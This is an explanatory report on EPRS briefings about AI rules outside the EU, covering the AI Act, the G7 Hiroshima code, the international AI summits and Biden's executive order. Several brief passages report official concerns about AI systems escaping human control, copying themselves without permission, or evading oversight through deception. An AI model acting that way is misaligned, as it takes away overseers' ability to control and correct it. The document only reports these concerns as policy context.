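# European Parliamentary Research Service briefings on AI governance outside the EU

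## What EPRS is and how it measures other countries' AI rules

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is the in-house research department of the European Parliament, the elected chamber that passes EU laws together with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Parliament set it up on 1 November 2013 by combining several support services, according to EPRS's *About* page. Its researchers write background papers for members of the Parliament (MEPs) and their staff, answer questions from individual members and run the library. The public can read the papers online.

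*About EPRS* describes the service's job as "independent, objective and authoritative analysis" of policy issues relating to the European Union. This EU focus shapes how it covers foreign AI rules. An MEP usually needs to know about American or Chinese rules because an EU law is under consideration, and EPRS papers tend to treat the foreign rules as background to that law.

EPRS produces nearly 1,000 publications a year, according to its *Publications* page. *Selected recent publications* (2018) sorts them into at a glance notes, briefings, in-depth analyses and studies, which differ mostly in length. An at a glance note has two pages, a briefing up to 12 and an in-depth analysis up to 36, according to Dunn's University of Leicester blog post, *European Parliament Research Service EPRS* (2016). Briefings in the series "EU Legislation in Progress" follow one proposal through the lawmaking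 process, and EPRS updates them at key stages. Tambiama Madiega of EPRS's Members' Research Service wrote the one on the EU's AI law, *Artificial intelligence act* (2021), which had reached a fourth edition by September 2024.

Another series, "What think tanks are thinking", is essentially a reading list. In the June 2023 issue, Grajewski (2023) wrote three short paragraphs on the progress of the EU law, then listed about forty links to work from Brookings, Bruegel, Chatham House and others. Grajewski covered the rest of the world in two sentences, noting that the US and China were working on AI regulation and that the US and EU hoped to negotiate a voluntary code of conduct for AI firms. Grajewski did not summarise or judge the linked papers, so their inclusion does not imply that EPRS agrees with them.

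Madiega's briefing ends with a disclaimer that also appears in *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), another EPRS paper. According to the disclaimer, the content is the "sole responsibility of its author(s)", and opinions in it should not be taken as an official position of the Parliament. MEPs set the Parliament's position on AI by voting. Madiega's description of the early American approach to AI as "lenient" is therefore one analyst's view.

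### The AI Act as the yardstick

The background to nearly all this work is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. It can differ from what other governments and organisations have produced in whether it is binding, whom it covers, how it defines risk and who enforces it.

As an EU regulation, the AI Act is binding law in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. Madiega calls it the "first binding worldwide horizontal regulation on AI". "Horizontal" means that it applies across sectors rather than to a single one, such as medical devices. "Worldwide" is loosely placed, but it means that nobody else in the world had passed such a law before, not that the whole world has to obey this one.

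The Act covers providers, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and deployers, who use AI systems in their work. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's client note, adds importers and distributors. The Act applies to a Californian provider that sells an AI system in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. Suppose a recruitment agency in Singapore ranks job applicants with software on its own servers and sends the ranking to an employer in Lyon. The Act covers the agency because the employer uses the ranking in the EU, even though the software never entered the EU.

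Madiega's briefing describes the AI Act's reach outside the EU less accurately in the September 2024 edition than in the June 2023 one. The earlier edition correctly lists third-country providers that place systems on the EU market among those covered. The later edition mentions firms outside the EU only under the rule for systems whose output is used in the EU, so a reader would think the Act reaches fewer of them than it does. Both editions note that the Act excludes military systems. The later one adds exclusions for defence and national security, and for systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

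Risk, for AI systems, depends mainly on what the system is for. As Madiega sets out in the 2024 edition, the Act sorts systems into four tiers:

- **Prohibited practices.** These include building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, inferring emotions in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
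- **High risk.** A system gets here either as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or through its use in a listed area, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing or border control. Its provider must test it, control the quality of its training data and pass a conformity assessment before selling it.
- **Transparency risk.** Chatbot users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must label deepfakes.
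- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and the like carry no further duties.

A system used in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

General-purpose AI models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their own products, so they do not fit a scheme based on purpose. Lawmakers therefore gave them a separate chapter. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content, though the rules are lighter for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its reach and capabilities could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, its provider must also assess and reduce those risks, protect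 the model against cyber attacks and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, based on factors such as the number of users and the degree of autonomy. Madiega reports that the legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks the threshold is too high.

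Madiega also misinterprets the unit of the threshold. The briefing defines "FLOPs" as floating-point operations *per second*, a measure of a computer's processing speed, but the Act's threshold is the total number of operations used in training, however long they take. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days. An MEP who mistook the threshold for a speed would misunderstand which models the rule covers.

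Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, as it does for any large technology firm. Madiega says this maximum applies to both prohibited practices and breaches of "requirements on data". Under Article 99 of the Act as adopted in 2024, it applies only to prohibited practices, and the maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3%.

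National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, and the AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists a bigger enforcement role for the AI Office among this year's changes to the Act. Providers still do much of the checking before sale, since in many cases they may carry out their own conformity assessments. Madiega cites academics who warned when the Act was proposed that firms could simply declare themselves compliant.

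As of December 2026, the bans apply, including those lawmakers added this year, as do the duties on general-purpose models and the transparency rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These dates come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an "at a glance" timetable note that EPRS last updated on 21 October 2026. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have started in August 2026 and August 2027. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

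The note gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Council and the Parliament adopted the Omnibus, but the regulation's official title, as reproduced in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), is dated 8 July. The regulation has been in force since 27 July.

### The rest of the world in one box

Madiega's briefing is thirteen pages long, including notes. It covers AI policy outside the EU in a boxed paragraph of about 200 words on the second page and in a few remarks near the end on cooperation with the US.

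In the September 2024 version of the box, Madiega wrote that the US had started out lenient but that calls for regulation were growing. The White House had released guidelines called the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and President Biden had signed an executive order. Chinese agencies had approved "some guidelines" on generative AI. The UK had announced a "pro-innovation" approach that relies largely on existing laws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had adopted non-binding principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had issued recommendations on AI ethics in 2021. The G7 had agreed guiding principles in 2023, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, had adopted a convention in May 2024. The box ends by noting that the EU and US were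 seeking a "mutual understanding" on trustworthy AI through their Trade and Technology Council.

The box covers each of these in about a clause, with eleven words on Biden's order, twelve on the G7 principles, and thirteen on the Council of Europe's treaty. It has very little on the four points of comparison. Madiega describes the OECD principles as non-binding and the American blueprint as guidelines, but does not mention whether the treaty is binding, whom the executive order covers, or what happens to a company that ignores the G7 principles. The most precise comparison with a foreign rule is in an endnote, where Madiega compares the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with the 10^26 at which Biden's order required companies to report a model to the government.

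The clause on China is the weakest. The generative AI measures that Chinese agencies issued in 2023 are binding on companies that offer such services to the public, but the clause calls them "guidelines", which puts them in the same class as the American blueprint. The clause links to an article on LinkedIn.

Madiega rewrote the box as events developed. Comparing the June 2023, March 2024 and last editions shows what was added and removed.

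| | June 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early leniency, mounting calls for regulation | Adds the AI Bill of Rights blueprint and Biden's order | Unchanged |
| China | Consulting on a proposal | Has issued some guidelines on generative AI | Has approved some guidelines |
| United Kingdom | Working on principles | Has announced an approach based largely on existing laws | Unchanged |
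| OECD and UNESCO | Texts of 2019 and 2021 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| G7 | Absent | Guiding principles of 2023 | Unchanged |
| Council of Europe | Working on a convention | Finalising it | Adopted it in May 2024 |
| AI summits | EU lawmakers call for one | Absent | Absent |

Most of the growth happened between June 2023 and March 2024, when governments were busy. Some of it covered older material, such as the blueprint the White House had published in October 2022. The last row concerns a summit on advanced AI. In June 2023 Madiega reported that EU lawmakers wanted Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene one. The British government held one that November, and another followed in Seoul the next May, but oddly the box had dropped the subject by then. Other phrases were kept after they were out of date. For example, all three editions call the Trade and Technology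 Council "newly established", though it dates from 2021.

So an MEP can use the box as a list of things to look up, but it doesn't distinguish treaties from press releases.

### How EU rules travel

EPRS wrote more about other countries when it examined how far the EU's own rules reach. *The global reach of the EU's approach to digital transformation* (Niestadt and Reichert, 2024) covered the AI Act, then still a draft, and the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets. It described three ways such laws matter abroad. Several apply directly to foreign businesses that serve people or companies in the EU. They may also shape business practice and national legislation elsewhere through the "Brussels effect". Finally, the EU takes part in negotiations on global rules, where it promotes fundamental rights and compatibility with its own law.

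Direct application is the most solid of these because it follows from the text of the AI Act, needs no foreign government's consent, and is enforced with fines. Negotiation is also real, but its results depend on what other states will sign, and an EU delegation that insists on compatibility with EU law is partly trying to avoid changing the EU's own rules.

The Brussels effect is much harder to identify. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012 for a market mechanism. A company that wants EU customers has to meet EU rules. If running two versions of a product costs more than running the strict version everywhere, the company applies the EU rule worldwide. Having paid to comply, it may then want its own government to impose the same rule on its rivals, which can spread the law to that country too.

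Whether this works for AI depends on how easily a company can offer a different version of its product in the EU. A general-purpose model is trained once, so a developer that documents the training data and tests the model for the EU has also done so for the model it sells in other countries. But high-risk duties apply to particular uses, so a company can run the conformity assessment only for its European version, or keep a feature out of Europe. The mechanism should therefore be stronger for general-purpose models than for the recruitment and credit-scoring systems that much of the Act covers.

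Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised a different problem in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024). They argued that the AI Act is at heart product-safety law, and that countries that copy it may adopt that technique without the wider protection of fundamental rights that the EU says it wants to promote. Madiega's briefing supports their description of the Act. The Commission modelled its proposal on the EU's general scheme for products, in which a manufacturer shows conformity and applies a CE mark, as on toys and lifts. In the EU, data protection law and a charter of rights apply alongside the Act, but a government that borrows only the Act does not get those protections.

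The evidence that other countries copy the EU's AI rules is mixed. South Korea's parliament passed a framework law in December 2024 with extra duties for "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk tier. None of the three countries in Madiega's box had done anything similar by the time of the last edition, and the UK had expressly chosen to rely on existing laws. The EU, in turn, based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the one the OECD had agreed.

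In the EPRS paper *Making Europe an AI continent*, Niestadt (2025) wrote that regulation alone "cannot make the EU a technological leader", and that the European Commission was paying increasing attention to competitiveness and moving away from its earlier focus on rules for using AI. The paper responded to the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), which set out to make the EU a global leader in AI. Niestadt found that the EU was still far behind in scale, investment and uptake, had too little private funding, and relied on foreign cloud services and chips. Industry wanted simpler rules, while civil society groups warned against giving up democratic safeguards.

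The Omnibus followed a year later, and it weakens the case for a Brussels effect. No company has yet had to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules, so there is no compliance cost to spread over a world market and no working example for a foreign parliament to study. Niestadt and Reichert wrote only that EU rules "may" influence others, and at the end of 2026 the evidence supports no stronger claim about the high-risk rules.

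Niestadt was reporting a change in the Commission's priorities. EPRS analysts follow the Commission's proposals, so their subjects tend to change when the Commission's do. That doesn't mean EPRS dropped regulation for investment. It was already covering investment in 2024, when Madiega co-wrote an at a glance note on AI investment in the EU and worldwide, the same year as the last edition of the AI Act briefing. EPRS has since covered both the Commission's investment plan and the delay that lawmakers obtained.

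## The G7 Hiroshima process and the AI summits

EPRS papers on AI, including Madiega's briefing, give little space to the G7's Hiroshima process and the international AI summits. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), an "at a glance" note published in August, is the EPRS paper closest to the subject. It explains the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models but doesn't mention the G7's code, which addresses many of the same companies. EPRS may have covered both subjects elsewhere. The G7 and summit texts are public and mostly short, so MEPs can also read them directly.

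### What the G7 agreed in October 2023

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* of 30 October 2023, the leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the code. The EU also takes part in the G7, and it developed the principles jointly with the seven, according to *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

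The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has eleven principles for "all AI actors" (those who design, develop, deploy or use advanced systems). The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the eleven headings almost word for word and adds practical advice for developers of the most advanced systems. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies can all endorse the code. The G7 leaders welcomed both texts on the same day, but the principles still contain a promise to write a code.

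The code asks organisations to:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks before and during deployment, using both internal and independent outside testing;
2. look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, for instance by paying people who report flaws;
3. publish a report on every significant new release, with its capabilities, its limits and the results of safety tests;
4. share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
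5. adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy;
6. protect their models from theft, including by their own staff;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, through watermarks or similar techniques, where this is technically feasible;
8. carry out and fund research on safety;
9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education;
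10. help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate;
11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The two texts differ most under the first heading, where the code lists seven kinds of risk that the principles leave out. Under the code, developers should consider whether a system could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and whether it could interfere with critical infrastructure, copy itself or train other models. The list also covers bias and breaches of privacy, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

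Most of the code's advice uses "should", "encouraged" or "as appropriate". In a few places the code uses "organizations commit to", but it does not specify how an organisation makes that commitment.

### Who reports, and what a report contains

In 2023 the G7 also promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed the code. It gave the OECD this task in 2024, during Italy's presidency, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire based on the eleven actions, and the OECD publishes the answers online. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the topics as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety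 research and the advancement of human and global interests.

The OECD does not check the answers in the reports before publishing them, and it does not certify that an organisation follows the code.

The OECD published reports from 19 organisations in April 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Its list had 25 reports by the end of that year, and another 35 followed in 2026, 31 of them on one day in October. The OECD says in *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it analysed all 25 first-round reports, but this appears to be a mistake. Its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, came out in September 2025 and covers 20 organisations, and the other five reports are dated later.

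Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to report, according to the OECD (2025). The list also includes the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school, which has reported twice. It does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, so some of the growth probably came from the French government's encouragement.

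The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20 reports, which vary a great deal. Developers of highly capable models describe capability levels at which they add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documents describing their models, while those that sell to other businesses mainly disclose information in contracts. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few have adopted watermarking or similar tools. According to the summary, comparison is sometimes difficult because the framework's loose definition of advanced AI allowed both frontier developers and small teams working on regional language models to take part. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty.

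The same summary concludes that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception". Twenty volunteers are thin evidence for that.

A revised questionnaire followed on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November, fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral AI, the French model developer, had pledged but was not on the list.

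### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began two days after the G7 published its code. They involve many more governments than the G7, including China's, and their declarations are political statements with no legal force.

| Summit | Main document | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
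| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced then available. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from systems that escape human control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study these risks together and to develop national policies, which could differ. On the summit's second day, a smaller group, without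 China, backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the EU, along with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, supporting the use of the G7 code and the creation of public AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, signed a longer statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers were more specific about the dangers than the leaders at Bletchley had been. They described models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without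 permission. They planned to work with companies to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

Developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The commitments concern risk management and transparency and set three outcomes for companies to achieve, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies had joined by February 2025, when the UK government updated the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

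France called its event the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets the new name as a move from safety to adoption, which means getting businesses and public services to use AI. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applies only to civil uses. Its priorities still include safe and trustworthy AI, alongside wider access, jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counted 58 countries, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, including bodies such as the African Union Commission.

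Reuters reported that the US gave no immediate reason for staying out. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a British government spokesperson cited concerns about national security and global governance, and denied that Britain's decision had anything to do with the US.

Both governments endorsed the declaration in New Delhi a year later, as did China, Russia and Iran. The text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) helps explain why. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note" of charters, platforms and playbooks that nobody has to use. A short passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not include the words "risk" or "safety", or the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

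Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI. That seems right, though a government gives up very little by signing such a text.

### The case for adoption, and the case against

European politicians and AI developers in Paris argued that too much red tape was holding back innovation, as Computer Weekly's *Global leaders decry AI red tape* reported. French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure, and von der Leyen launched a €200 billion European initiative, saying global leadership was "still up for grabs", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

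The complaint about red tape was about laws such as the AI Act, and most of the Act's duties had not yet started. It is a weak argument about the summits, since neither Bletchley nor Seoul had imposed any legal duties.

India had a better argument. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, presents the summit as a move from aspirational declarations to implementation, with a country of the Global South as host for the first time. A speaker on the Brookings podcast *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* similarly argued that preventing harm is extremely important, but that governments also need to discuss how to build and spread useful systems. A country without a frontier developer gets little from a meeting about testing frontier models and has more to gain from affordable computing power and trained staff, both of which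 the New Delhi Declaration covers.

Critics objected that the summits had moved away from safety. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* welcomed the investment but thought it should not hide the summit's "real failures", which it linked to the race between the US and China. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) found that attention had moved "almost exclusively" to competition. In New Delhi, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, still insisted that safety could not be ignored, according to NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored* (2026). She also endorsed the summit's declaration for the EU. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents this as strengthening global AI governance, which is an overstatement.

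The critics are right about the main problem. Governments could have pursued adoption and safety together, and in Seoul they had called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The arguments for adoption are reasons to add subjects to the agenda, but they don't show that the dangers named at Bletchley had become smaller or that another forum had taken over the work on thresholds. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

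The G7 leaders also changed direction, committing in June 2025 to more use of AI in the public sector, a "roadmap" to help smaller companies adopt it, work on its energy demands, and partnerships with developing countries, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. Their June 2026 summit addressed a narrower safety question, the risks chatbots pose to children and young people, and they stressed that providers should build in protective settings by default. The Council's timeline includes the Bletchley and Seoul summits but not those in Paris and New Delhi.

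Work on the Hiroshima process continues below the level of leaders. The Friends Group, made up of governments that support the process, announced an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. There are also more places to discuss AI than in 2023. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, discuss a UN forum that is making progress and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China.

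### The G7 code next to the AI Act

The G7 code is not binding. It is intended as guidance for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, of which the AI Act is one.

The code is aimed at developers of "the most advanced AI systems" anywhere in the world, but it has no test for which systems qualify. Each organisation decides for itself, so those that have reported include a preparatory school as well as OpenAI. The AI Act instead applies to companies based on their links to the EU, and it uses a computing threshold to identify the largest models.

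The G7 code and the AI Act are closest on risk. The code's list of dangers resembles the Act's idea of systemic risk in general-purpose models, and is more explicit about weapons and self-copying than the Act's basic definition. But the code has no equivalent of the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it does not cover a recruitment tool built on an ordinary model. Both rule some things out entirely, but the Act names the banned practices, while the code says only that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that, for example, "undermine democratic values", which a company would struggle to apply in practice.

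The G7 code has no penalties and no supervisor. A company that ignores it, or overstates its safety testing in a report to the OECD, risks embarrassment if someone notices. National laws against misleading customers might also apply in some cases.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, found that the AI rules of G7 members are highly interoperable. This supports using the code as a common reference, although a text that imposes no obligations is more easily compatible with every member's law. Regulation also has some influence on how organisations report. The OECD found that the first organisations to do so had used frameworks such as the AI Act to help them classify risks.

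### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. AP's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025) described it as a complement to the AI Act, which distinguishes it from the G7 code.

According to Marcelin and Apraxine, the Commission chose independent experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The experts began drafting in July 2024, and nearly 1,400 participants joined the first round. They missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The fourth and final version has 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

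The EU code is much more specific than the G7 code on copyright, for example. The G7 code encourages organisations to take "appropriate safeguards" for protected content. Under the EU code, signatories promise among other things that their web crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what automated visitors may collect. A regulator can check whether a crawler obeys the file. Rights-holders told the drafters that robots.txt gives them too few options, but they could not agree on a replacement.

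The EPRS note accurately describes the code as non-binding guidance on how providers can meet their obligations, but it omits the main reason to sign. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) is clearer about the code's purpose, describing it as a tool to ease compliance while other bodies write the standards.

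Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Marcelin and Apraxine report. Its models must still meet the AI Act's requirements in the EU, and Meta has to demonstrate this in some other way. Verdict reported in 2025 that the Commission planned for the AI Office to enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for those already on the market. By contrast, Meta faces no consequences if it doesn't answer the OECD's questionnaire.

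The note covers the politics well. It points out that the code had to turn the Act's obligations into technical detail just as the Commission was trying to simplify its rules and European companies were calling for a pause. It is less careful in repeating outside experts' view that frontier AI safety is "a shared goal by all key global leaders". By August 2025 that view needed a caveat, because the US and the UK had declined to sign the Paris summit declaration six months earlier.

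Marcelin and Apraxine also write that the Commission can give the code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, unless a qualified majority of member states' representatives votes against it. The Hiroshima process has no equivalent step. They expected harmonised standards to supplement the code within a few years. Those standards are still largely missing, so developers of general-purpose models depend mainly on the code for detailed guidance.

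## US executive action on AI

In January 2024, EPRS published *United States approach to artificial intelligence* (Szczepański, 2024), an "at a glance" note. It dealt briefly with Congress and the states and at more length with the executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. Szczepański called the order a positive step that would be hard to implement. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

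An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The note doesn't mention this, although Trump had already promised in December 2023 to cancel the order. MEPs needed to know this to judge how far to rely on the American rules.

### Congress, and two errors

Szczepański doubted that Congress would pass a broad AI law, and the figures in the note support this. In the 2021–2022 Congress, members introduced at least 75 bills on AI or with AI provisions, and six became law. By June 2023, members of the next Congress had introduced at least 40 and passed none. Szczepański also counted nine AI bills passed since 2015 and 33 pending in November 2023.

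The laws Szczepański highlights mostly concern the government itself. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, for example, organises federal research. None of them puts duties on companies the way the AI Act does, so describing them as steps "to regulate AI" overstates what they do.

Congress enacted fewer than 30 AI bills between 2017 and May 2025, out of hundreds introduced, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, EPRS's counterpart in Washington. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions in spending or defence laws.

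One of the note's international figures is badly wrong. Szczepański writes that Stanford University found the number of countries with laws containing the term "AI" grew from 25 in 2022 to 127 in 2023. Those are the numbers of countries whose legislation Stanford searched for the 2022 and 2023 editions of its AI Index, an annual statistical report. Only 31 of the 127 had passed a law mentioning AI since 2016.

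The other, small error is that Szczepański dates the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to January 2023, when the White House published it in October 2022. The same sentence mentions a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which did come out that January, so Szczepański may have confused the two dates.

### What Biden ordered

The note divides the order into eight policy fields:

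1. **Safety and security.** Developers of the most powerful systems must share test results with the government, and agencies must write standards and tests, including some against the use of AI to make dangerous biological materials.
2. **Privacy.** Agencies must review how they use personal data bought from brokers and support privacy-preserving techniques.
3. **Civil rights.** Landlords, benefits programmes and federal contractors get guidance on discrimination by algorithms (the note has "logarithmic discrimination").
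4. **Consumers, patients and students.** Agencies must promote responsible use in healthcare and education.
5. **Workers.** The government must develop best practices and report on the effects on jobs.
6. **Innovation and competition.** The order supports research and makes it easier for skilled foreigners to come.
7. **Leadership abroad.** The government must expand its work with other countries and on standards.
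8. **Government use.** Agencies get guidance, faster purchasing and more AI staff.

This summary is fair. The full text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and consists almost entirely of instructions to agencies. The main exception is the duty to share test results. The note omits which developers had to report and what happened if they refused, details an MEP would need to compare this duty with EU law.

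Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of any safety tests, but they did not have to make the model safer. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which wilfully withholding information can bring a company a fine of up to $10,000 and an individual up to a year in prison. The EU AI Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models go up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

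### The comparison with the AI Act

EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act about six weeks before the note came out. Szczepański briefly compares the US and EU approaches, relying almost entirely on the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS took the order as confirmation that the US would not adopt the EU's risk classes. It thought Congress was unlikely to pass a broad law and expected "a bottom-up patchwork quilt of executive branch actions".

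CSIS was right about risk classes for private companies. Biden's order did not classify their products by purpose, so a firm selling recruitment software had no new federal duties comparable to those in EU law.

The contrast was weaker for the government's own use of AI. Two days after the order, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued draft guidance. It directed agencies to test and monitor uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These categories are close to the EU's idea of high-risk use, although they applied only to agencies. Szczepański mentions the guidance but not the categories. The Trump administration kept a version of them, called "high-impact AI", in an April 2025 memorandum that still requires agencies to manage risks, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

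The reactions reported in the note were mostly favourable. Observers called the order "landmark" and "sweeping", polls found support among voters of both parties, and industry largely welcomed it. Some Republicans in Congress complained of regulatory burdens and an unlikely timetable. Brookings thought the US also needed a data privacy law. The body of the note attributes the view that the order was a good first step to "many experts", but the summary states it as fact, so a hurried reader would take it for EPRS's own assessment.

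### Two compute thresholds

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. In the EU, the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations must therefore notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Under Biden's order, the provider did not have to report the model.

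| Training operations | AI Act | Biden's order, until January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No presumption of systemic risk | No report |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | No report |
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumption of systemic risk | Report |
| 5 × 10^23, mainly biological sequence data | No presumption of systemic risk | Report |

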